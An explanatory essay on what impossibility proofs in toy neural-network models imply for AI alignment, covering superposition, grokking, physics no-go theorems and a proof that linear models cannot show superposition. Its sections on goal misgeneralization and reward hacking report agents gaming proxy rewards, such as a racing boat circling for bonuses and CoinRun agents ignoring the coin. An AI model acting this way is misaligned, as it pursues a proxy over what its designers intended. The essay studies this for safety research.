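# What impossibility proofs in toy models tell us about alignment failures

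## Solvable models and the four phenomena studied with them

A toy model, or solvable model, is a learning system deliberately simplified so that researchers can work out its behaviour by proof or exact calculation. The networks behind present AI systems have up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers and are hard to analyse this way, so theorists study smaller, related models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares these models to the hydrogen atom in physics, which is simple enough to solve and gives physicists intuition about cases that are not. Some theorems about toy models bear on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because they rule out a troublesome behaviour in those models that deep networks sometimes show.

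A pair of very small networks gives a plain case. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built two networks that squeeze a long list of numbers into a short one and then try to restore the original. Each number in the long list stands for a feature, meaning some property of an input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. The short list has fewer places, or dimensions, than there are features. Both networks multiply the input x by a grid of weights W to get the short list, multiply by the same grid turned on its side to get back, and add a constant b. One of them stops there:

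x′ = WᵀWx + b

The other then sets every negative output to zero, an operation that goes by the name of ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Without the ReLU, the network provably gains nothing from representing more features than it has dimensions. With 20 features and five dimensions, the linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, regardless of how often the features occurred. The ReLU network did the same when features were common, but when they were rare it kept more than five by letting their representations overlap. Adding the ReLU was enough to make the proof no longer apply. In a smaller version with two dimensions and five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the five representations formed the corners of a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" such as large language models.

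### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training changes the weights so as to lower a loss, which measures the error on a set of training examples. Squared loss adds up the squares of the gaps between the network's outputs and the right answers. In gradient descent, a computer works out which small change of the weights would lower the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats:

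new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so weights stay large only if this reduces the loss enough to offset the decay.

Networks often have more parameters than training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) taught modular arithmetic to a small network with about 400,000 parameters, which in their best-known run learned from fewer than 5,000 equations. When parameters outnumber examples like this, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly and have the same training loss. The one a training run reaches depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and the weight decay. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) regard this as a central difficulty for alignment in *You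 Are What You Eat*, because two networks with equal training scores can compute their answers in different ways and so behave differently outside training.

The last ingredient is the nonlinearity. A stack of purely linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, and networks escape this limit by applying a function such as ReLU between layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much ReLU can add. A network stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂ between two independent features, each present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). ReLU(h) then recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features are present, because h is then 0 and both are read as absent. The ReLU readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout recovers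 exactly half at every p, because half of the variance in h comes from the other feature.

### From linear models to large networks

The simplest solvable model is the linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. Training changes only the weights. Under squared loss, the error surface is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and theorists can write down formulas for the path gradient descent takes and the point where it ends.

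A deep linear network has several layers of weights and no nonlinearity between them. It computes only linear functions, but the layers multiply one another, so it learns by nonlinear dynamics. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear*, networks, solved the case of two weight layers, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and specially chosen starting weights. The task then splits into separate patterns, or modes, each linking some combination of inputs to some combination of outputs with a strength s. The network's grasp of a mode, u, obeys

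τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Starting from a small value, u stays nearly flat for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off at s. The waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so strong patterns come first. When learning ends, the network holds the best approximation that its number of hidden units allows. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also tracked linear networks with small random starting weights and, on the same task, a nonlinear network, though they expected that second match to depend on the problem. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would have theorists solve models of this family first, on the ground that the way layers amplify each other explains several effects in deep networks, grokking among them. The network without ReLU in the opening example belongs on this rung, since it has two layers of weights, although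 Elhage and colleagues call it the linear model after the function it computes.

In the kernel regime, a full nonlinear network trains in such a way that its internal features barely change. Its output is then close to a first-order approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) depends on the input but stays fixed during training, so the network behaves like a linear model over a large set of fixed features. For squared loss and small steps, theorists can state the final predictor exactly and predict its average error on new data. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) traced this regime to scale. If a network's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights need to move only by an amount of order 1/α to fit the data. The same network can therefore train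 either in this regime or in the feature-learning regime, in which its internal features change substantially. Simon and colleagues show a network of 200 hidden units whose weights hardly move when the multiplier is 30, but regroup around the true features of the task when it is 0.1.

It is debatable how much of practice falls in the kernel regime. Networks in this regime can fit their training data completely and still do well on new data, but *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes them as significantly less powerful than fully trained ones. Chizat and colleagues also saw standard image-recognition networks get worse as they approached the regime. But Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model, happens close to the kernel regime.

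The models in this ladder are not strictly nested. A deep linear network is linear in its input but nonlinear in its weights, while a network in the kernel regime is linear in its weights but nonlinear in its input, so a theorem about one need not hold for the other.

Small nonlinear networks, such as the ReLU network in the opening example, are nonlinear in both respects. Exact results exist for particular cases, such as targets that depend on only a few directions in random data, networks whose nonlinearity is squaring, and modular arithmetic. For some of these tasks, theorists have proved that feature learning needs fewer examples than any kernel method. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no common framework covers these cases. Often only part of a model can be solved exactly. For example, Elhage and colleagues calculated the exact loss of a few natural arrangements for two features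 in one dimension and three features in two, but for larger versions they relied mainly on training the network and examining the result.

Large networks are at the top level. Researchers can record all their weights and intermediate values, and have found regularities, such as loss falling steadily as networks get larger, but nobody can solve their training exactly. Our knowledge of superposition, grokking and the other phenomena at this level comes from experiments.

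### Superposition and grokking

Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. It matters for alignment because it makes networks harder to inspect. Each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts, so an inspector can't detect a worrying concept by checking whether one particular neuron is active. Simple detectors can also mislead. In the two-feature example of Shi and colleagues, a linear probe would recover only half of the variance of a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

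The toy networks showed that superposition can happen. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes extracting features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, links the toy networks to later efforts to untangle superposition in language models. It is less certain that superposition causes the confusing neurons in large models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to several concepts without it, and the usual extraction methods can return sensible-looking features even where it is absent.

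Grokking occurs when a network starts to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues trained a network on half of all the division problems modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. It answered the training problems almost perfectly after fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the test problems barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They ran this case without weight decay to show how long the delay can be; in other runs, weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most alternatives. The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough to learn from, and with more data, training and test accuracy rose together.

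The worry for alignment is that monitoring could miss such a change. A developer who watched only the training score would have thought the network was finished at step 1,000 and had no warning that its behaviour on new inputs would change completely, in this case for the better. Grokking, a pattern in the timing of learning, and superposition, a way of storing information, make misaligned behaviour harder to foresee or find, though neither is itself misaligned behaviour.

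### Goal misgeneralization and reward hacking

The remaining two phenomena are failures of behaviour. Researchers usually describe them in terms of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to act in an environment such as a video game. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. A reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens at each step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less, and the expected return is its average over the runs a policy produces. Training is a search for a policy with a high expected return.

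In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays capable in new situations but acts as if pursuing a goal other than the one it was trained for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agents still got past enemies and obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin. Reaching the end was a proxy goal, meaning that pursuing it required nearly the same behaviour as pursuing the intended goal in training, but different behaviour elsewhere.

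Goal misgeneralization differs from plain incompetence in a new setting, which is often a milder failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When it was paired with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the guide skilfully and got a large negative score, whereas random movement would usually have scored 0 or 1. Greater ability can make goal misgeneralization worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of the world and a faulty model of what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world makes it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

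Reward hacking means doing better on an imperfect proxy reward while doing worse on the true reward. In one boat-racing game, the boat went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example. An owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally, but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic then earns more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. A pair of rewards is hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, as these do. This matters for alignment because designers can rarely write down everything they care about, and an agent that gets better at maximising what they did write down may move away from what they wanted.

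In both failures an agent capably does the wrong thing. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct, while the boat agent optimised an incorrect reward. The score usually distinguishes the two failures, because the CoinRun agent earns little once the coin moves, whereas the boat agent's score keeps climbing. Correcting the reward would therefore help the boat agent but not the CoinRun agent.

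### Exclusion results and no-guarantee results

Negative theorems about these phenomena come in two kinds. An exclusion result proves that a phenomenon cannot occur in a given model. For example, no solution that minimises squared loss in the linear network of the opening example contains superposition. A no-guarantee result proves that no choice of a given kind rules out a failure. For reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, every proxy reward forms a hackable pair with the true reward unless the two rank policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

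An exclusion result can falsely reassure people who extend it to systems that do not meet its premises, for example by applying the linear theorem to the ReLU network. People can also be too alarmed by a no-guarantee result, which shows that a bad outcome remains possible but not how often training will lead to it. Skalse and colleagues say of their own theorem that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

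## What follows when a phenomenon proved impossible occurs anyway

An exclusion result and an observation of the excluded phenomenon can both be correct. The theorem concerns a toy model and the observation concerns a deep network, so the two conflict only if the deep network meets every premise of the theorem. The argument that connects them has three steps:

1. If premises P₁ to Pₙ all hold for a system, the phenomenon cannot occur in it (the theorem).
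2. The phenomenon occurs in this deep network (the observation).
3. Therefore at least one of P₁ to Pₙ is false for this deep network.

If a theorem proves that a phenomenon cannot occur under assumptions P₁ to Pₙ, and the phenomenon occurs anyway, it follows by contraposition that at least one of the assumptions is false. The theorem and the observation don't establish which one.

The argument also requires the phenomenon's name to mean the same thing in steps 1 and 2. Suppose a theorist defines grokking as test accuracy that stays at chance until long after the training data are fitted, while an experimenter uses the word for any lag between training and test accuracy. The experimenter's network could then meet all the theorist's other premises and still grok in the experimenter's sense. The definition of the phenomenon therefore belongs on the list of premises.

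The shorter that list of differences, the more precisely the argument identifies the cause. Elhage and colleagues' two small networks differ only in the ReLU, so only the ReLU can explain why one shows superposition and the other does not. A large language model differs from the linear network in its loss, data, optimiser, size and architecture, and any of these could explain a difference in behaviour.

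### Three conclusions that do not follow

The ingredient missing from the toy model may not be enough to produce the phenomenon. The theorem establishes that the phenomenon is absent when all the premises hold, but not what happens when one of them fails. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, ReLU removed an obstacle to superposition, but the features also had to be rare for superposition to occur. Similarly, the delay that Power and colleagues found in modular arithmetic disappeared when they gave the same kind of network more data.

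When a deep network shows a phenomenon that was proved impossible in a linear model, depth or nonlinearity need not be the cause, even though they are the most conspicuous differences between the two. The linear network of Elhage and colleagues had two layers of weights, so depth alone did not produce superposition there. In CoinRun, the coin was at the right end of every training level, so a linear learner trained on the same levels would have had no more evidence than the deep network about whether to pursue the coin or the end of the level. A deep network can also violate a premise of the proof without the violation affecting the phenomenon.

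The third mistake is to conclude that every linear setting lacks the phenomenon. The theorem covers only linear models that also meet its other premises. Suppose we keep the model linear but change the loss to one that counts only wrong choices. The model has to sort inputs into four classes using a two-dimensional summary. It can give the classes four directions: up, right, down and left. An input from the "up" class then scores 1 for up, 0 for left and right, and −1 for down. The correct class also scores highest for the other three, so the loss is zero even though the model has fitted four features into two dimensions. A linear model that kept two classes and dropped the other two could not tell the dropped ones apart.

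### The parts of a no-go theorem

Physicists have a long record of proving things impossible and then finding a way to do them. They call such proofs no-go theorems, which Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, divides into five elements. Physical assumptions, expressed in a mathematical structure and within a framework, lead to a consequence that contradicts either a goal or a background assumption. Dardashti writes only about physics, but the linear network fits the scheme well.

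| Element | What it covers | In the linear network |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the theorem appears to rule out | Superposition |
| Physical assumptions | Claims about the system | Squared error is the right measure of loss |
| Mathematical structure | The objects that represent these claims, and the tools of the proof | The output is a linear function of the input |
| Framework | The kind of theory in which the proof takes place | A study of the weights with the lowest loss, rather than of the path training takes |
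| Background assumptions | Well-supported claims from outside the derivation | Training does reach those weights |

The "goal" that a no-go theorem proves impossible need not be desirable. Some theorists prove such a theorem because they want to rule the goal out, as a safety researcher would want to rule out reward hacking.

A contradiction can be resolved by denying any of its elements. Denying a framework means moving the question to another one, where the answer may differ. For example, a theorem about the weights with the lowest loss does not determine what a network does halfway through training. Many assumptions combine several claims, so it is also possible to give up only part of one. "The model is linear" combines linearity in the input with linearity in the weights. Deep linear networks give up only linearity in the weights, and networks in the kernel regime give up only linearity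 in the input.

Dardashti observes that physicists have often responded to a no-go theorem by abandoning the goal. This is understandable, since nobody has yet achieved the goal, while the theorem's other elements seem to be part of established physics. Once an experiment has demonstrated the phenomenon in a deep network, however, the "goal" has been achieved. Either one of the other elements must be wrong, or the theorist and the experimenter mean different things by the phenomenon.

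Dardashti thinks the mathematical structure used in an impossibility proof gets too little attention. Evidence can directly support a physical assumption, but it can at most show that a mathematical structure is too narrow for some observation, and there are always more general structures left to try.

### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped to find hidden variables, further facts about a particle that would settle each result in advance. The probabilities would then reflect our ignorance, as they do in a coin toss. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out such variables. According to Dardashti, physicists took the proof for thirty years to show that finding them was impossible, and two physicists still called it "rather decisive"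 in 1963.

By then a counterexample had been in print for more than a decade. The physicist John Bell recalled that in 1952 he "saw the impossible done" in papers by David Bohm. Bohm described particles that always have definite positions and are guided by a wave, an idea Louis de Broglie had put forward in 1927. Bohm's theory gives the same statistical predictions as ordinary nonrelativistic quantum mechanics.

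Bell (1982), in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave*, explains which premise failed. Von Neumann assumed that when one quantity is a weighted sum of two others, its value is the same weighted sum of their values. This is true of averages in quantum mechanics. Hidden variables, however, would have to fix individual results, and for these the assumption breaks down. Take a particle whose spin, measured along any direction, comes out as +1/2 or −1/2. The spin along a diagonal is the sum of the horizontal and vertical spins divided by √2, so the assumption would require

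±1/2 = (±1/2 ± 1/2)/√2

The right-hand side can only be 0 or about ±0.71. No choice of signs makes the equation true, so von Neumann's premise excluded every hidden-variable theory of this kind from the start.

Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables closely matches the contrapositive argument. *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) lists four assumptions in the proof. Two link physical quantities to mathematical objects called operators, and two concern averages. If hidden variables exist, at least one assumption must fail for groups of particles that share the same hidden values. Von Neumann blamed the assumptions about operators, which are central to quantum mechanics, and concluded that the existing theory would have to be "objectively false". He overlooked the assumption that averages add even for quantities that can't be measured together. This assumption can fail within each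 group and still hold when the groups are pooled, which leaves the predictions of quantum mechanics intact. Grete Hermann, a philosopher and physicist, noticed the gap in 1935, and Bell found it independently in the 1960s.

Some historians and philosophers reject this account. *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub, 2010) argues that Bell misconstrued the proof. *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) adds that von Neumann claimed to have excluded only hidden variables that fit the basic structure of quantum mechanics. Dieks also finds that leading physicists of the 1950s did not think Bohm had refuted von Neumann. They pointed out that measurements in Bohm's theory do not generally reveal properties the particle already had, which is the kind of departure they thought the proof required.

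Part of the dispute is about whether additivity is a premise at all. Bub and Dieks treat it as defining the sum of two quantities that cannot be measured together, and a definition cannot be false. Mermin and Schack reply that another assumption already defines such sums, so additivity makes a further claim. If Dieks is right, the story of thirty lost years is exaggerated. The logical point holds either way, because hidden-variable theories are possible and each has to give up something von Neumann assumed.

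### The Coleman-Mandula theorem

Von Neumann had at least written down the premise that failed. In another of Dardashti's examples, the premise was missing from the list.

A symmetry in physics is a change that leaves the laws unchanged. Some symmetries concern space and time, such as moving or rotating an experiment. Others are internal, such as exchanging protons for neutrons, which the strong nuclear force affects in the same way. In the 1960s physicists tried to merge the two kinds into a single structure in which each affects the other. They hoped this would explain why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass and would group particles with different spins into one family.

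A series of no-go theorems followed. In 1964 McGlinn proved that the merger was impossible under two simple conditions, and in 1965 O'Raifeartaigh relaxed them. O'Raifeartaigh's mathematics permitted some mergers, but he rejected them because they clashed with other physics. One, for instance, needed more than four dimensions of space and time. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved more generally, from five explicit conditions, that the two sorts of symmetry can exist side by side but cannot mix. Work on the merger then largely stopped.

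Between 1971 and 1974, three groups mixed them anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. None had set out to evade the theorem, and their original papers did not mention it. They had dropped the assumption that a Lie algebra describes the symmetries, which was not one of the five conditions. In a Lie algebra, two small transformations A and B combine through the difference AB − BA. The new theories used graded Lie algebras, in which some pairs combine through the sum AB + BA instead. Mathematicians had introduced this structure in the mid-1950s.

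In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius proved a narrower impossibility result. If both kinds of combination are allowed, supersymmetry is the only way to mix the symmetries.

The same thing could happen with a toy model. A researcher might check a deep network against every premise a theorem lists, find them all true, and still see the phenomenon it rules out. So the premises P₁ to Pₙ have to include every assumption the proof uses, including any the theorem doesn't list.

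Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are "(at first) best understood as go theorems", because they indicate which assumptions to change. In support, he lists further theorems from particle physics that theorists have got around. The list omits theorems that have held, so it shows that this happens but not how often. Bell ended his paper with the suspicion that "what is proved by impossibility proofs is lack of imagination". But he made an exception for proofs about local causality, roughly the principle that distant events cannot influence each other instantly. Bohm's theory violates that principle, so it is not a counterexample to those proofs.

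### How far a theorem should move an estimate

The contrapositive argument leaves open how likely each premise is to be the false one. Simple probability can help us estimate this using credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1.

Consider first a developer who has not yet trained the network and rates some failure as 0.5 likely. The developer then learns of an exclusion result and has a credence c that the network meets all its premises. If it does, the failure cannot occur. If it does not, the theorem is silent, and the developer keeps the old estimate:

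P(failure) = c × 0 + (1 − c) × 0.5

If the developer's credence c that all the theorem's premises hold is 0.2, the probability of failure falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. With c = 0.9 it would fall to 0.05. c can be low even when each premise looks safe. For example, if there are fifteen independent premises and the developer holds each with credence 0.9, c is about 0.21. If the developer knows that a premise is false, as when a theorem about linear models is applied to a ReLU network, c is 0 and the probability of failure stays at 0.5.

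A network that nearly meets the premises may be nearly safe, as the developer might argue, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. This could come from robustness analysis, which checks whether a result survives changes to its assumptions.

Now suppose we train the network and the failure appears. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the theorem have two premises, one about the data, held with credence 0.9, and one about the optimiser, held with credence 0.5. If the premises are independent, there are four possibilities.

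| Case | Credence before | Credence after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 0.45 | 0 |
| Only the data premise false | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Only the optimiser premise false | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Both premises false | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The failure eliminates the case in which both premises are true. If the failure is equally likely in each of the other three cases, dividing their credences by their total, 0.55, gives the updated credences. The data premise is then false with probability 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, and the optimiser premise with probability 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91. These add up to more than 1 because both premises may be false.

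The premise that was already in doubt is therefore more likely to be the false one. But this depends heavily on the assumption that the failure is equally likely in all three cases. Suppose instead that the failure occurs with probability 0.9 whenever the data premise is false, but only 0.05 when the optimiser premise alone is false. The data premise is then false with probability 0.8 and the optimiser premise with probability 0.6, so the data premise is now more likely to be false, even though it was the more trusted of the two. Experiments that change one premise at a time can supply these likelihoods, which the theorem and the original observation do not provide.

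With large networks, researchers usually know in advance that several premises are false. If the developer had known from the start that the optimiser premise was false, and the failure was equally likely whether or not the data premise held, the probability that the data premise is false would have stayed at 0.1. The developer would have learned nothing from the failure about which premises hold. Researchers in this position still have to find out which of the violated premises allowed the failure.

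### What a minimal model can refute

Toy models can also show that something is possible after all. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff has defended this use since 2009, focusing on minimal models, which have no established resemblance to any real system. In *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* (2013), he holds that we learn from a model when it justifies changing our confidence in a hypothesis about the world. A minimal model can do this by undermining a claim that something is impossible or that some cause is necessary.

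Grüne-Yanoff's main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 checkerboard model. Schelling scattered two kinds of token at random over a board. A token moves if more than half of its neighbours are of the other kind, and it goes to a vacant square where fewer than half are. After repeated moves, the board separates into blocks of one kind. The board does not represent a real city, and Schelling did not claim that people move house by this rule. But many people had believed that residential segregation requires racist preferences, and the model produced segregation from only a wish not to be in the minority. According to Grüne-Yanoff, this gave anyone confident in the old belief reason to be less confident. The model showed only that segregation might arise this way, since the real process may be different.

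One objection is that a model world shows only what is possible in that world. One answer is that a model whose parts fit together is credible, as a realistic novel is. Sjölin Wirling (2021), in *Is credibility a guide to possibility*, doubts that such coherence is enough. Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes that psychics have foreseen, is coherent even if such foreknowledge is impossible. Readers can reject the story as impossible only if they already know something about what is possible in the real world, and defenders of minimal models have yet to specify that background knowledge.

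Sjölin Wirling also points out that there are several kinds of possibility. Showing that faster-than-light travel is possible in some very broad sense does not refute the claim that the laws of physics forbid it. To refute an impossibility claim, a model has to establish the same kind of possibility that the claim denied.

Fumagalli (2016) rejects the whole thesis in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*. In *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), he argues that such models teach us about real systems only when we add information or assumptions about those systems. But he notes that Grüne-Yanoff also thinks minimal models need empirical information before they can support a hypothesis about a particular real situation, so the disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest.

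A small ReLU network is itself a neural network, whereas the checkerboard only represents a city. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found is therefore a direct counterexample to the claim that no neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions, and accepting it requires no judgement about the model's credibility. The objection still applies to claims about language models. The pentagon removes one argument that superposition is impossible in language models, which is that it is impossible in all neural networks, but finding out whether superposition occurs in language models requires examining them.

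### Why "may occur" and "will occur" need different proofs

A single example is enough to prove that a failure may occur, but proving that it will occur requires covering every case in some class, or at least nearly every case. An exclusion result rules out the failure in every case, so refuting one shows only that the failure may occur.

For neural networks, "may occur" can mean either that some setting of the weights produces the failure or that some training run reaches such a setting. Calculating the loss for a hand-picked arrangement of features establishes only that the setting exists. Elhage and colleagues also trained their networks and found the overlapping arrangements in the results, which shows that training can reach them.

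A proof that a failure will occur has to establish where training ends up, so it needs premises about the starting weights, the optimiser and the data. Each of these is another premise that a deep network may not meet. Saxe and colleagues' formula for deep linear networks also establishes what training will do, though it doesn't concern a failure, and its derivation requires special assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights.

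The earlier arithmetic therefore applies to alarming theorems as well as reassuring ones. Suppose a theorem proves that some failure is certain under its premises, and a developer has credence 0.2 that the network meets them all and otherwise rates the failure 0.5 likely. The probability of failure becomes

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

This is only 0.1 higher than before. If the developer already accepted that the failure was possible, a proof that it may occur would not justify even that increase.

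A proof that a failure cannot be ruled out does not predict whether it will happen. Whether a hackable pair of rewards leads to actual reward hacking depends on the optimiser and on where the agent starts, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues includes no assumptions about either. Experiments on deep networks have similar limits. The CoinRun experiments showed that a deep network can learn the wrong goal, but how often this happened depends on the levels and training method used, so a developer who uses others has to measure the rate again.

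## Why a linear model under squared loss cannot show superposition

The proof that a linear model under squared loss cannot have superposition is short enough to give in full, and it shows which premises the result needs. Linearity is only one of them, and researchers have since obtained superposition by changing others.

Elhage and colleagues worked with artificial data so that they would know the true features. An input x lists the values of n independent features. Each feature is active with probability p and otherwise 0, and an active feature takes a value drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1. As before, x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. The number of dimensions, m, is smaller than n. Every feature has an importance Iᵢ, and training minimises the average of

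Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

"Toy Models of Superposition" uses rare features of unequal importance because natural data seem to have them. For instance, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, and a floppy-ear feature helps a dog-breed classifier more than most other features do. Column Wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i in the m-dimensional space. Its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if it does not.

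### The proof for the linear network

Without the ReLU, the output is Mx + b, where M = WᵀW. The best b makes the average error of every output zero, so only the features' variation around their averages matters. All features have the same variance σ², and because they are independent, their contributions to the squared error add up. The average loss becomes

L = σ² × [ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iᵢ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² ]

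Elhage and colleagues call the two sums feature benefit and interference. The feature-benefit sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The interference sum grows whenever two directions are not perpendicular, because feature j then contributes to the output for feature i. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so representing more than m features always causes some interference.

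That does not yet settle the matter, since a little interference might be a fair price for an extra feature. The Eckart-Young theorem of 1936 rules this out. Take a grid A with √I₁ to √Iₙ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and a grid B that is M with each row i multiplied by √Iᵢ. The expression in square brackets is the squared distance between A and B, meaning the sum of the squared differences between their entries. B has rank at most m, because everything in it passes through m numbers. According to the theorem, the rank-m grid closest to a diagonal grid keeps the m largest diagonal entries and replaces the rest with zeros. Therefore

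L ≥ σ² × (sum of the n − m smallest importances)

A network reaches this minimum if it gives each of the m most important features its own perpendicular direction and drops the others. In the network with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, the best linear solution leaves about 17% of the loss that the network would have if it kept no features. No other M does as well, so every overlapping arrangement has a higher loss.

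When features are equally important, blending them can achieve the same loss as keeping some and dropping the rest. With two features and one dimension, W = (1/√2, 1/√2) stores a blend of the two and returns their average for both. This has the same loss as keeping only one feature, and it recovers half the variance of each. In general, the shares of variance that a linear network with m dimensions recovers from n such features add up to at most m, so blending can only spread that total over more features.

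Squared loss in a linear network depends on the data only through means, variances and covariances. The probability p affects the loss through σ², which multiplies every term equally and so cannot change which solution is best. A feature that equals 1 in one input out of a hundred has a variance of 0.0099, and the linear network treats it exactly like a feature that is always present with the same variance. If features differ in how often they occur, the network represents those with the largest product of importance and variance, and still gives each of them its own direction.

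The bound also holds for some networks that contain nonlinearities. Suppose a network computes m numbers in any way and then forms its outputs as weighted sums of them. The outputs can vary in only m independent directions, so the network loses the part of the target outside those directions. For uncorrelated targets of equal variance, the squared error from this loss is at least the bound above. The proof therefore depends on the readout being linear. The bound does not apply to the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues because its ReLU comes after the readout.

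### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has n = 2, m = 1 and equal importances. A dedicated direction, W = (1, 0), reproduces one feature perfectly and replaces the other with its average. The loss is the variance of the dropped feature, p/3 − p²/4.

The alternative is to point the features in opposite directions, W = (1, −1), so that the network stores only their difference. As in the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, the ReLU recovers either feature perfectly when it is active alone, and errors arise only when both are active. If their values are 0.8 and 0.3, the network stores 0.5 and returns 0.5 and 0, so both outputs are off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random values averages 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², and there are two outputs, so the expected loss is 2 × p² × 1/6 = p²/3.

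| Arrangement | Cost | Cost at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated direction, with or without ReLU | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.031 |
| Opposite directions (1, −1), no ReLU | 2p/3 − p²/2 | 0.062 |
| Opposite directions shortened to 1/√2, no ReLU | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.031 |
| Opposite directions (1, −1), with ReLU | p²/3 | 0.0033 |

With the ReLU, opposite directions give a lower loss than a dedicated direction whenever p is below 4/7. This advantage grows as features get rarer, because the loss from dropping a feature is proportional to p, while the loss from a collision is proportional to p². Without the ReLU, opposite directions give twice the loss of a dedicated direction at every p, and shortening them can only make the losses equal. A ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of removing them gives intermediate cases.

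The same reasoning applies to larger networks. When features are rare, most nonzero inputs have a single active feature. For these inputs, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, and a negative b can cancel small positive interference, though it also weakens the true signal. In the pentagon of five features, each direction overlaps negatively with the two directions 144° away, and the ReLU removes the resulting interference. Each direction also overlaps positively, by 0.31, with its two neighbours. In the trained networks, a slightly negative b offsets this positive interference, and slightly longer weights compensate for the weakened signal. Without a ReLU, the pentagon would have a loss of 7.5σ², compared with 3σ² for keeping two features and dropping three.

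### Sudden changes and regular shapes

The loss curves for dedicated and opposite directions cross at p = 4/7, so the arrangement with the lower loss changes abruptly there. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice melting. They mapped it by varying how rare both features were and how important the second was relative to the first, training ten networks at each setting. The networks either dropped the second feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or stored it opposite the first, and the boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. Weighting the losses above by importance gives the approximate boundaries. At p = 0.1, storing both features gives a lower loss than dropping the second if the second is at least about 6% as important as the first. At p = 0.5, it has to be at least two-thirds as important.

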